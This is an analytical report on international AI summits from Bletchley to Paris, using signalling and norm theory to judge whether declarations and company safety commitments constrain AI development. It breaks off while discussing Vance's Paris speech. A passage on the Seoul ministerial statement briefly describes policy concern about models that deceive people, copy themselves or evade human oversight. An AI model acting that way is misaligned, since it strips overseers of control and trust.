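# AI summits and the UN red-lines campaign: are governments moving towards limits on AI or away from them?

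## How to read a summit declaration, and what states had promised by 2024

AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers, AI companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and the UK hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025 and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The United Nations also took up the subject during these years. Most of these meetings end in a written statement. People who want limits on AI, meaning voluntary or legal rules that would stop or restrict some development or use of it, search each statement for signs that governments are moving towards such limits or away from them. The statements are hard to interpret because governments can usually agree on a short text even when they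 agree on very little.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the British idea of a global AI summit to a House of Lords committee, which suggested in 2018 that London host one by the end of 2019. The committee was focused on the ethics of everyday AI and thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, concern grew in Britain that leaving AI to existing regulators might not be enough. When the summit met in 2023, its subject was frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that its purpose was to identify next steps for developing such models safely.

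The summit series grew without a charter, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes it as improvised and heavily dependent on whichever country is hosting. The paper credits the format with speed, a regular rhythm and a focus on advanced AI that no other forum had. Written just before the Paris summit, it also warns that this focus could drift, and proposes a small semi-permanent secretariat and interim meetings, partly to track progress on earlier promises.

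### Declarations, resolutions, treaties and red lines

A declaration is a statement that governments endorse together but that has no legal force. If a government ignores one, the other signatories can do little more than complain. Lawyers call such texts soft law. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states keep the decisive say over soft-law commitments on AI at every step, from setting the agenda to carrying out what they agreed, no matter how many companies and campaigners take part. In practice, each signatory judges for itself whether it has done what it promised.

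Whether a UN resolution binds states depends on which body adopts it. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, makes recommendations to states. It can decide the UN's own affairs, such as by creating a panel or a yearly meeting, but it cannot order a government to regulate an AI company. The Security Council can bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) can veto a draft. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI "by consensus" in March 2024, which means only that no state called for a vote. States can join such a consensus despite considerable private reluctance.

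A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, normally by signing it and then ratifying it through their domestic procedures. Treaties vary greatly in how far compliance can be checked. Inspectors visit sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sketches what an inspected regime for AI might involve. An international agency would monitor whether states were applying agreed safeguards to frontier models, including by auditing data centres. A second agreement would bar exports of the most advanced chips to any country whose rules the agency had not certified, which would give states a reason to join. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to build, and no government had accepted obligations of this sort by 2024.

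A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that applies in all circumstances. It can appear in a treaty or in a voluntary pledge. One example would be a ban on letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A risk threshold is weaker because a developer that reaches it may continue after taking sufficient extra measures. Reporters confused the two at the Seoul summit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter of September 2025, asked governments for outright prohibitions.

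### Why signing a vague text reveals little

Governments cannot observe each other's intentions directly. A government can sign a statement whether or not it means to restrain its AI industry, so its signature does not help others tell whether it does. A costly signal would help, because it is an act that a government without that intention would not take.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two ways of sending a costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they create costs that they will suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically punishment by voters or domestic opponents, which political scientists call audience costs. Leaders sink costs when they incur them at the outset, whatever happens afterwards, for example by mobilising troops. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the distinction to AI in October 2023. It counted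 public commitments and votes in multilateral bodies as tying hands, and licensing requirements or large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. It also listed instalment costs, which a state incurs over time, for example by tracking how data centres use AI chips.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilising an army both costs money and improves the odds of winning, which changes what the state will want to do next. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. A national AI testing institute probably also does both. It costs money from the start, and it creates a staff of officials who know the risks and can object when ministers ignore them.

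A summit declaration can constrain governments only if an audience notices when one of them breaks it and punishes the breach. Vague wording prevents the first, since nobody can point to the moment when a government failed to cooperate "as appropriate". In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt the second in a related but harder case, in which the United States tries to convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a public promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gains by it. Patell and Guest add two problems that apply well beyond their case. The gains from breaking a promise may grow with the technology until they far exceed any damage to a government's reputation. Governments also change, so a signal that accurately showed what one administration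 wanted may be no guide to what the next one wants.

Domestic promises can also be weakly binding. The British government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that it had not yet done so.

When audience costs are this small, spending and law are better evidence of a state's intentions. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a formal model of how a state discourages a challenger, finds that sufficiently large audience costs work better as a signal than spending up front. When they are too small to prevent bluffing, the ranking reverses, and a state does better by committing in advance to how it will spend. The model concerns threats, and applying it to promises of restraint requires some caution, because a government that sincerely intends to hold back may also find it expensive to prove that.

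Martin's (2010) model in *International Institutions* is closer to the case of a summit. State A decides whether to join an institution. State B sees that decision and decides whether to cooperate with A. If B cooperates, A either cooperates in return or reneges. A may be reliable or unreliable, and B cannot tell which. Suppose, using invented numbers that fit Martin's assumptions, that cooperation is worth 6 to a reliable A and 2 to an unreliable one, and that reneging is worth 9 to either. The institution imposes a penalty of 5 on any member that reneges, so reneging is worth only 4 to a member. A reliable member cooperates, because 6 is more than 4, and an unreliable member reneges, because 4 is more than 2. Both types do better inside the institution than outside, so both join, and B cannot tell from A's membership whether A is reliable.

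B has only its prior guess about whether A is reliable. Let p be the probability that A is reliable, b what B gains from mutual cooperation and d what B loses if A reneges. Cooperating is worth the risk when pb − (1 − p)d > 0, that is, when p > d/(b + d). If B would lose three times as much from betrayal as it would gain from cooperation, it needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that A is reliable before it cooperates.

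The result changes if states must accept a burden to join. At a burden of 1, an unreliable state still has reason to join and bluff. At 7, even the reliable state stays out. Between 4 and 6, only the reliable state benefits from joining, so B can infer that a state that joins is reliable. In the version published in 2017, Martin concludes that existing members should demand more up front when a newcomer stands to gain a lot by reneging later. For limits on frontier AI, that describes the countries with the strongest AI industries.

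A state gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration and faces no penalty for breaking it. Without a penalty, reneging in the example yields 9 rather than 6, so even the reliable state breaks its word, and B has no reason to cooperate with anybody. In real diplomacy, some governments keep a promise because they already wanted to do what it required, but then the promise itself hasn't changed their behaviour. Martin cites research by Jana von Stein on an International Monetary Fund rule that forbids certain currency practices, which found that the legal commitment did little to constrain states and mostly screened for those that could comply easily. Martin also reports that military allies break their formal obligations in wartime about a quarter of the time. In a study of investment treaties that Martin describes, foreign investment rose only after both parties had ratified, not when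 they had merely signed.

If signing a declaration places almost no burden on a government, a refusal to sign can be more informative than a signature. But the government may have refused over a clause unrelated to limits on AI, so its reasons still need examining.

### How a norm grows, and which states it needs

Many rules that states now take for granted began as somebody's declaration. This is a reason not to dismiss summit texts too quickly, even though under signalling theory most of them count as cheap talk. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the life of a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour, into three stages. In the first, emergence, committed campaigners (they call them norm entrepreneurs) try to persuade a critical mass of states, usually through an organisation. If they succeed, the norm passes a tipping point and cascades, as more states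 adopt it under peer pressure, for legitimacy or esteem, even where nobody at home is demanding it. In the last stage, internalisation, states follow the norm without much thought. Women's suffrage, for example, took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, then spread to some forty-eight more in the next twenty years.

Many norms never reach the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, tentatively, that it rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. They give as much weight to which states adopt it. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. Countries that neither made nor used landmines were not critical to banning them. Britain and France, which produced mines, were closer to being critical, and they backed the ban in mid-1997, shortly before more than 120 states signed it that December. The norm spread even though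 the United States stayed out, so support from every critical state was not necessary in that case.

How far that last point applies to AI is debatable. A frontier model built in one country can reach users and do damage in all countries, whereas the American refusal to give up mines did not put mines in other countries' fields. Only a few companies build such models, mostly in the United States and China, so a norm against some dangerous kind of development would restrain very little of it if both countries ignored the norm. A norm against particular uses, such as putting an AI system in charge of a weapon, could do some good with fewer of the leading powers taking part.

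### Five questions for any text

These two bodies of theory suggest what to ask of each statement, vote or pledge.

1. How specific is the limit? A fair test is whether an outsider could name an act that would breach it. Norm scholars also argue that clear rules spread better than complicated ones, so vagueness may cost a text influence as well as force.

2. Do the states that it would restrain sign? The length of the list matters less than whether it includes the governments with jurisdiction over the leading developers, above all the United States and China.

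3. Is it binding, or can anyone check it? The two properties come apart. A treaty without inspectors can be broken in secret, and a voluntary pledge with published measurements can be surprisingly easy to monitor.

4. What does signing cost? The price may be money, a new law, a quarrel with domestic industry or an advantage given up to a rival. A government that was already doing everything in the text pays nothing by endorsing it.

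5. Does conduct follow? Here the comparison that matters is with what the government would have done without the text. That is seldom observable, but a change of course soon after signing is better evidence than a policy that was already under way, and a reversal soon after signing is strong evidence on the other side.

A text can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. The first one did.

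### Bletchley, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. Its best-known sentence is about the most significant capabilities of frontier models: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, UK government, 2023). The governments thought such harm could come from people misusing a model, or from developers failing to keep it aligned with what humans intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that could amplify disinformation. They also conceded that nobody fully understands the models' most significant capabilities, which makes them hard to predict.

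The declaration's achievement was its list of signatories, which included the United States and China as well as Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both Washington and Beijing signed. Twenty-eight states are about one in seven UN members, well short of Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of one third, but the signatories included the two states that mattered most for frontier AI.

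The governments resolved to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in a text of a few pages. The governments' agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective" national policies, which they acknowledged may differ according to each country's circumstances and laws. They said developers of powerful systems bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no limits, voluntary or otherwise, and it is hard to see how a signatory could have broken it except by refusing to talk.

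Natorski reads the Bletchley declaration as typical of multilateral documents on AI, which set every risk beside an opportunity. It opens with AI's potential for "wellbeing, peace and prosperity" and then turns to the dangers. This balance helps to get 28 signatures, but it also lets a government that later loses interest in the risks quote the same document in its own defence.

Still, the admission of catastrophic risk gave legislators and campaigners in 28 countries an official sentence to quote to their own governments, which is a weak form of tied hands. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister listed the summit's products: a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and an AI Safety Institute to build up the government's ability to test models. Britain had also pressed leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit.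 The institute was a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, and the United States set up one of its own. Neither institute restricted what companies could build, and Ritchie and colleagues point out that the UK refrained from regulating frontier development.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit, six months later, produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. The firmest promises came from the companies.

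Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) on 21 May. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The group was made up of the US and its rich partners, and did not include China, India or any African or Latin American state. The declaration calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", a broader focus than Bletchley's, and does not use the word "catastrophic". The leaders supported creating AI safety institutes and cooperation among them, and annexed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They only "note" the pledges that companies had just made, which in diplomatic drafting means acknowledging that the pledges exist without endorsing them.

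The ministers went further the next day. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the European Union. Compared with the Bletchley list, Mexico and New Zealand are new, and Brazil, Ireland and China are missing. China's absence matters most because governments came nearest to discussing a limit in this text.

The capabilities that worried the ministers included giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They also included a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. These descriptions are much more specific than anything in the Bletchley text. The governments said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to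 identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without adequate safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They set a loose deadline, stating "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France.

That phrase expresses only an ambition to make proposals, which the other governments would be free to ignore. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the press release that closed the summit, announced that 27 nations "commit" to work together. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* went further in its headline, although nobody had agreed to set red lines. Even a finished threshold would only have told developers when a model needed more safeguards, and a developer with enough safeguards could have carried on. The only international law the ministers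 named was older and not about AI: the chemical and biological weapons conventions, human rights law, and Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors.

Still, unlike Bletchley, the plan would visibly fail if governments had not put forward proposals by the time they met in France.

The companies' text is the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and South Korean governments announced on 21 May. The first sixteen signatories included most of the leading American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Zhipu.ai thus accepted a stricter text than the one the Chinese government did not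 join the next day.

Under the commitments, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it chose them. It also says how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches them. In that case, it may develop and deploy the model further only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below the thresholds. In the strongest sentence in any of the Seoul texts, the signatories commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risks below the thresholds. Each promised to publish a safety framework along these lines by the summit in France.

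That is a limit, though not a red line. Each company chooses its own threshold, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it, so two companies could sign the same commitment and stop at very different points. Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitment. They may also change their approach as the science develops, if they explain the change publicly, and may withhold commercially sensitive information.

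On the third of the five questions, however, the companies did better than the states. Their commitments include the expectation that "it should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. Journalists, employees and regulators can compare a company's later behaviour with its published framework, so a company that breaks its word could face an audience cost, if the audience cares. Velasco and colleagues believe that the summits gave safety teams more influence inside the companies, and that the commitments provided a starting point for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If they are right, the voluntary commitments were already having some of the early effects that norm theorists describe.

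Four more companies signed later, two of them Chinese, MLex (2025) reported, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. The companies' frameworks and the governments' proposals on thresholds had both been due in Paris in February 2025.

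## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025: from safety to action

The Paris summit took place at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The hosts had spent a year preparing a meeting on subjects other than thresholds and safety frameworks, and very little of its official business dealt with severe risks from frontier models.

### A new name and a larger meeting

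In the Bletchley Declaration, governments said they expected to keep meeting at "future international AI Safety Summits". Six months later, in their statement from the AI Seoul Summit, ministers called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 may help to explain why the United States refused to sign in Paris, but the new title was in use about eight months before then.

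The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trustworthy AI, and global governance. Bruno Fuchs, who chaired the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament's lower house, listed them at a hearing a few days before the summit, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). Frontier risk, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, could be discussed in Paris only under trustworthy AI or outside the main programme.

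The meeting was also far bigger. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that the British had capped theirs at 100 people from about 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. Caroli thought the size made consensus much harder to reach but suited France's aim of attracting interest and investment.

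### Why France changed the subject

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, gave the parliamentary committee several reasons. France wanted to make AI more concrete by showing what it could do in health, industry, climate and education. It also had a clear economic objective, she said, which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. With the United States and China ahead, France bet on local talent and on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The hosts also wanted a final declaration that reflected a consensus on "inclusive" development.

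Bouverot also hoped that more people would try AI for themselves, because she thought experience would reduce their fears. Governments at Bletchley had instead worried that nobody fully understood the models, and using a chatbot does little about a danger that its developers cannot yet measure.

The preference for open models is also hard to reconcile with the risk thresholds the Seoul ministers had planned. A threshold is useful if a developer can withhold or withdraw a model that exceeds it, but a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot take them back. A few weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled investors with a cheap and capable open model, and Bouverot took this as proof that openness gives newcomers a way to compete.

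At the end of the first day, Macron made the economic case to investors in a speech that mixed French and English. He announced €109 billion of private investment in France over the coming years, much of it for data centres (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He said France could offer 35 sites and plentiful nuclear electricity, so it did not need to "drill, baby, drill", as Trump had urged, and could just "plug, baby, plug". He promised to simplify regulation and to approve data centres the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, with a fixed deadline, shorter procedures and one person in charge. The word "safety" does not occur in the speech, but Macron said leaders would discuss "smart regulation" the next day. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that by then he was stressing the need for "rules" and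 a "framework of trust".

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more explicit about the break with earlier summits. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) told the leaders that those summits had laid the groundwork for safety, "But this Summit is focused on action." She said that companies had released three generations of increasingly powerful models in little over a year, and that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within another year. Governments at Bletchley had cited the pace of change as a reason to study the risks urgently, whereas von der Leyen cited it in a speech arguing that Europe must accelerate. She defended the EU's AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people, then promised to cut red tape.

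Von der Leyen also announced that the EU aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and a new Commission initiative called InvestAI would add €50 billion. The €200 billion includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training the most complex, or frontier, models, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

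If spending shows a government's intentions better than signing a declaration does, the investments announced at the Paris summit deserve the most weight, and they were meant to speed up AI development. The totals exaggerate what governments themselves put in, because private firms were to supply most of the money, and announced investments can shrink or fail to arrive. A country can build data centres and also restrict what companies train in them, but a government that has just staked its prestige on attracting AI developers has a new reason to avoid burdening them.

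### What the Paris statement asks of its signatories

The summit's main text is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In its six paragraphs, the signatories say they want wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, better coordinated governance, and AI that is open, ethical and safe. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

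Most of the verbs in the statement describe or acknowledge something. The signatories "have discussed", "recognize", "underline" and "commend". Only one sentence covers what they themselves will do in future, which is to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and continue working on transparency.

The summit also produced some practical projects. Nine countries (Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia) founded a platform to support open data, tools and training in the public interest. Fuchs put the budget of the associated foundation at €2.5 billion over five years. The International Energy Agency was to help run an observatory of AI's energy use, and a network of other observatories would study AI's effects on jobs. The signatories also reaffirmed that they would start a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel at the UN, as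 member states had agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Several of these undertakings cost money, and an outsider could check whether they happened, but none would restrict the development or use of AI.

The contrast with the two earlier texts is plainest on the subjects that matter most for limits.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
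| Gravest harm | "serious, even catastrophic" | "severe" risks | Risks to information integrity |
| Weapons | Concern about biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Not mentioned |
| Loss of human control | Models that depart from human intent | Models that deceive, copy themselves or evade oversight | Not mentioned |
| Safety testing | A responsibility of developers | Shared guidelines and outside evaluations | Not mentioned |
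| Risk thresholds | Not mentioned | Proposals due before Paris | Not mentioned |

The Paris statement does not contain the words "frontier", "catastrophic", "severe" or "threshold". "Risks" occurs once, in the sentence about information integrity. The closest reference to testing is the word "audit", in a list of activities that the public-interest platform might support. The statement also does not mention the AI safety institutes, through which the Seoul ministers had planned to share test data and write common testing guidelines.

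The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" did survive in the Paris text, where it appears twice, each time at the end of a longer string of adjectives. The Seoul ministers had used it too, but they had also described the dangers they had in mind. Without such a description, a government could reasonably claim to be honouring the phrase with a privacy law or a campaign against disinformation. The statement's paragraph on safety opens by calling for "Trust and Safety", the technology industry's usual name for content moderation. That may be a coincidence, but it fits a paragraph in which the only risk mentioned is to information.

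The same paragraph praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety, and says that the signatories "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. The Paris statement does not repudiate the earlier texts, and a generous reader could conclude that they still stood. But it adds no further work to them and makes nobody responsible for continuing them. Velasco and colleagues had warned about this kind of drift just before the summit.

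These omissions cannot have been a last-minute concession to the American vice-president, JD Vance, who attacked "excessive regulation" from the summit stage on 11 February. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all member states had already approved the text, as a non-binding instrument, by the evening of 6 February. The draft that officials circulated the next day, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is nearly identical to the final version and also contains nothing on severe risks. Only one sentence changed noticeably. The draft credited the participants with working towards a map of existing AI governance, while the final text has them merely taking note of discussions in other forums.

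### How many countries signed

Reports of the number of signatories range from 58 to 64, partly because the official lists differ. The French president's office released the statement with 73 numbered signatories. The first 58 entries are states, but Estonia appears twice, so the list contains 57 states. The other 15 entries are organisations, including the UN, the university Sciences Po and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The copy of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement on the Canadian prime minister's website lists Estonia once and also includes Cambodia, making 58 states, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.

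The other figures mostly follow from how people counted the organisations. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) gives 60 "countries", which is the Canadian total with the two unions included. CSIS gives 61 "countries and regional blocs", one more than that list supports. The trade magazine HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, which matches the number of lines on the French list down to the Council of Europe, before the research institutes and campaign groups begin. Late signatures may account for some of the difference, since BOOM reported at the time, in *India, France Lead AI Summit as US, UK Refuse to Sign Declaration*, that more countries might join.

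The safest figure for the number of states that supported the Paris statement is 58. All but the Vatican are UN members, so about 30 per cent of the UN's membership supported it, close to the one third at which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest a norm may begin to spread by itself. However, it is hard to say which norm that would be, because a state could comply with the statement without prohibiting or restricting anything.

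China and India both signed. India's signature was unsurprising, since it co-chaired the summit and was due to host the next one. China returned as a signatory after staying off the Seoul ministers' statement, although its officials had taken part in the discussions there. It therefore endorsed the two texts that proposed no thresholds for frontier models, but not the one that did. Three texts are too few to establish a motive, but China's signature in Paris is poor evidence that it would accept limits, because the statement contained none.

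### What became of the Seoul promises

In Seoul, the UK government had announced that countries were agreeing "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". No shared thresholds emerged in Paris. Of the 27 countries that had made the plan in May 2024, 21 signed the Paris statement nine months later, which proposed no thresholds, set no new date and did not mention the plan. Officials may have worked on drafts out of public view, but the only part of the governments' plans that could visibly fail had failed. The governments seem to have faced almost no audience costs, to use Fearon's term, for this failure.

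Companies did better, though unevenly. The four late signatories (Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI) joined on the eve of the summit, MLex reported. The non-profit evaluator METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's policy was a draft dated 20 February, ten days after the deadline.

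METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such policy: Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI, and all three Chinese companies (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Mistral's lack of a policy was awkward for the hosts, because it was France's leading developer and Macron celebrated its new agreement with the carmakers Peugeot and Citroën in his speech.

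The promise to stop in extreme cases was the only actual limit in the Seoul texts, so the policies' contents matter more than their number. METR compared the twelve policies and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in eight and conditions for halting development in seven. One of those seven was from Magic, which had joined late, so only six of the sixteen companies that accepted the limit in Seoul had written down when they would stop developing a model: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

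The policies also differed in how much an outsider could check. OpenAI's was fairly precise. Under it, the company graded each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical, and could deploy a model only at medium or below and continue developing it only at high or below. xAI's draft described benchmarks that "could be used" to measure dangerous capabilities. Cohere concentrated on risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. These are real problems, but not the ones that had worried the ministers in Seoul.

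A week after the summit, the Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, found that ten of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. It considered the thresholds in even the better policies vague and incomplete. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarised the same tracker as showing that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. CSIS was more favourable, writing that many of the companies had complied. The disagreement is largely about whether companies deserve credit for publishing any framework or only for publishing one that does everything they promised.

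The companies' record was stronger than the governments'. A public deadline, a named list of signatories and a few outsiders tracking progress were enough to get most of the leading American developers to publish frameworks, several of them in the weeks around the summit, but Mistral and the Chinese companies did not follow. According to CSIS, none of the companies that published a framework presented it at the summit, and they used the stage to show off new products instead.

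The scientists were the only group to deliver in full and on time. In Seoul, ministers had said they looked forward to the final version of Yoshua Bengio's report before the French summit. That version, the first International AI Safety Report, came out at the end of January 2025 with over a hundred contributors. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes a dilemma for governments. If they act too early on thin evidence, they may impose measures that prove unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared.

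This report was the shared evidence base that the Bletchley signatories had said they needed in order to act, but the Paris statement, Macron's speech to investors and von der Leyen's address do not mention it. CSIS found that the concept of safety had almost vanished from the official documents, while Bengio was "omnipresent" at the roughly one hundred side events held around the summit. Some of these events dealt with loss of human control over frontier models, and China used the occasion to announce its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Safety was therefore still discussed in Paris, but mostly among people who already cared about it.

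### Critics and defenders

Many people who had welcomed the Bletchley summit were dismayed by Paris. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was so vague and unambitious. CSIS, which reports both reactions, adds that the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and the need for guardrails, had increased enormously since Bletchley.

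Amodei had a commercial interest, since Anthropic already had a safety policy and common rules would have burdened it less than some of its rivals. His complaint could still be right, and what happened to the thresholds supports it. The Future of Life Institute's advice is harder to assess. If a text requires nothing of governments, signing it may give them an unearned reputation for responsibility, which they would not get by refusing. But a refusal shows that a government finds the text too weak only if the government says so, since the United States also refused and did not want a stronger text.

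The case for the French approach is that it drew in a wider range of countries. For many of them, the pressing problem with AI is that they have too little of it, or that foreign companies control all of it, and a summit devoted to catastrophic risk offers them few reasons to come. Laura Kupe, one of three people from civil society whom New America interviewed about the summit, welcomed the support of "Global Majority" countries, meaning those outside the rich West, such as South Africa, India, Brazil and Nigeria. Another, Faisal Lalani, was pleasantly surprised that more governments had not followed Washington in declining to sign the summit's statement. The argument has some merit, because a rule on frontier AI that only a few rich countries had discussed would look illegitimate to everyone else, and African signatories did rise from three at Bletchley to seven in Paris.

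Yet an agenda centred on frontier risk had not kept India, Brazil and Nigeria from signing the Bletchley Declaration, with its sentence about catastrophic harm. The rest of the growth is also less impressive than it looks. The Canadian list contains 36 states that were not among the original 28 at Bletchley. Of these, 21 are EU members, and the EU had signed at Bletchley as a bloc. New Zealand had joined the Bletchley Declaration later, and Mexico had signed in Seoul. That leaves 13 newcomers, including Norway, Monaco, the Vatican, South Africa, Senegal and Thailand. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US were among the original 28 but are missing from the list.

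It is also unclear whether the agenda attracted the new signatories. The British had invited about 30 countries and the French more than 100, so a longer list of signatories was likely whatever the text said. Nobody tested whether Senegal or Thailand would have signed a statement that covered both access to AI and severe risks. The Seoul ministerial statement had covered safety, innovation and inclusivity together, with specific language on weapons and loss of control, and Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia had agreed to it.

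Some of the summit's sympathisers doubted that it had achieved much of what it set out to do. Nicolás Grossman, the third of New America's interviewees, also thought the participants had missed an opportunity, in his view to address the deep global inequalities that AI contributes to. Lalani wanted future declarations to address more specific problems and include more commitments that poorer countries had initiated. Some European officials went further and told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits, so that governments could concentrate on the commitments they had already made elsewhere, including at the United Nations.

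## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom had done more than most governments to build up official testing of frontier models. Each founded an AI safety institute after the Bletchley summit, and the two institutes signed a cooperation agreement in April 2024. On 11 February 2025 both governments declined to sign the Paris statement, but their explanations had little in common. Much of the press still treated the refusals as one decision. SiliconANGLE's *Paris AI Summit* (2025), for example, put both countries in a headline about refusing an agreement on "safe" and "inclusive" AI.

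### Vance's speech

Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its refusal. The best public evidence of its thinking is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit that day, although none of his four main points was about the summit's text. Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), shows that Vance began by telling the leaders that his subject was AI opportunity, not safety, which he recalled as the theme of an earlier summit.

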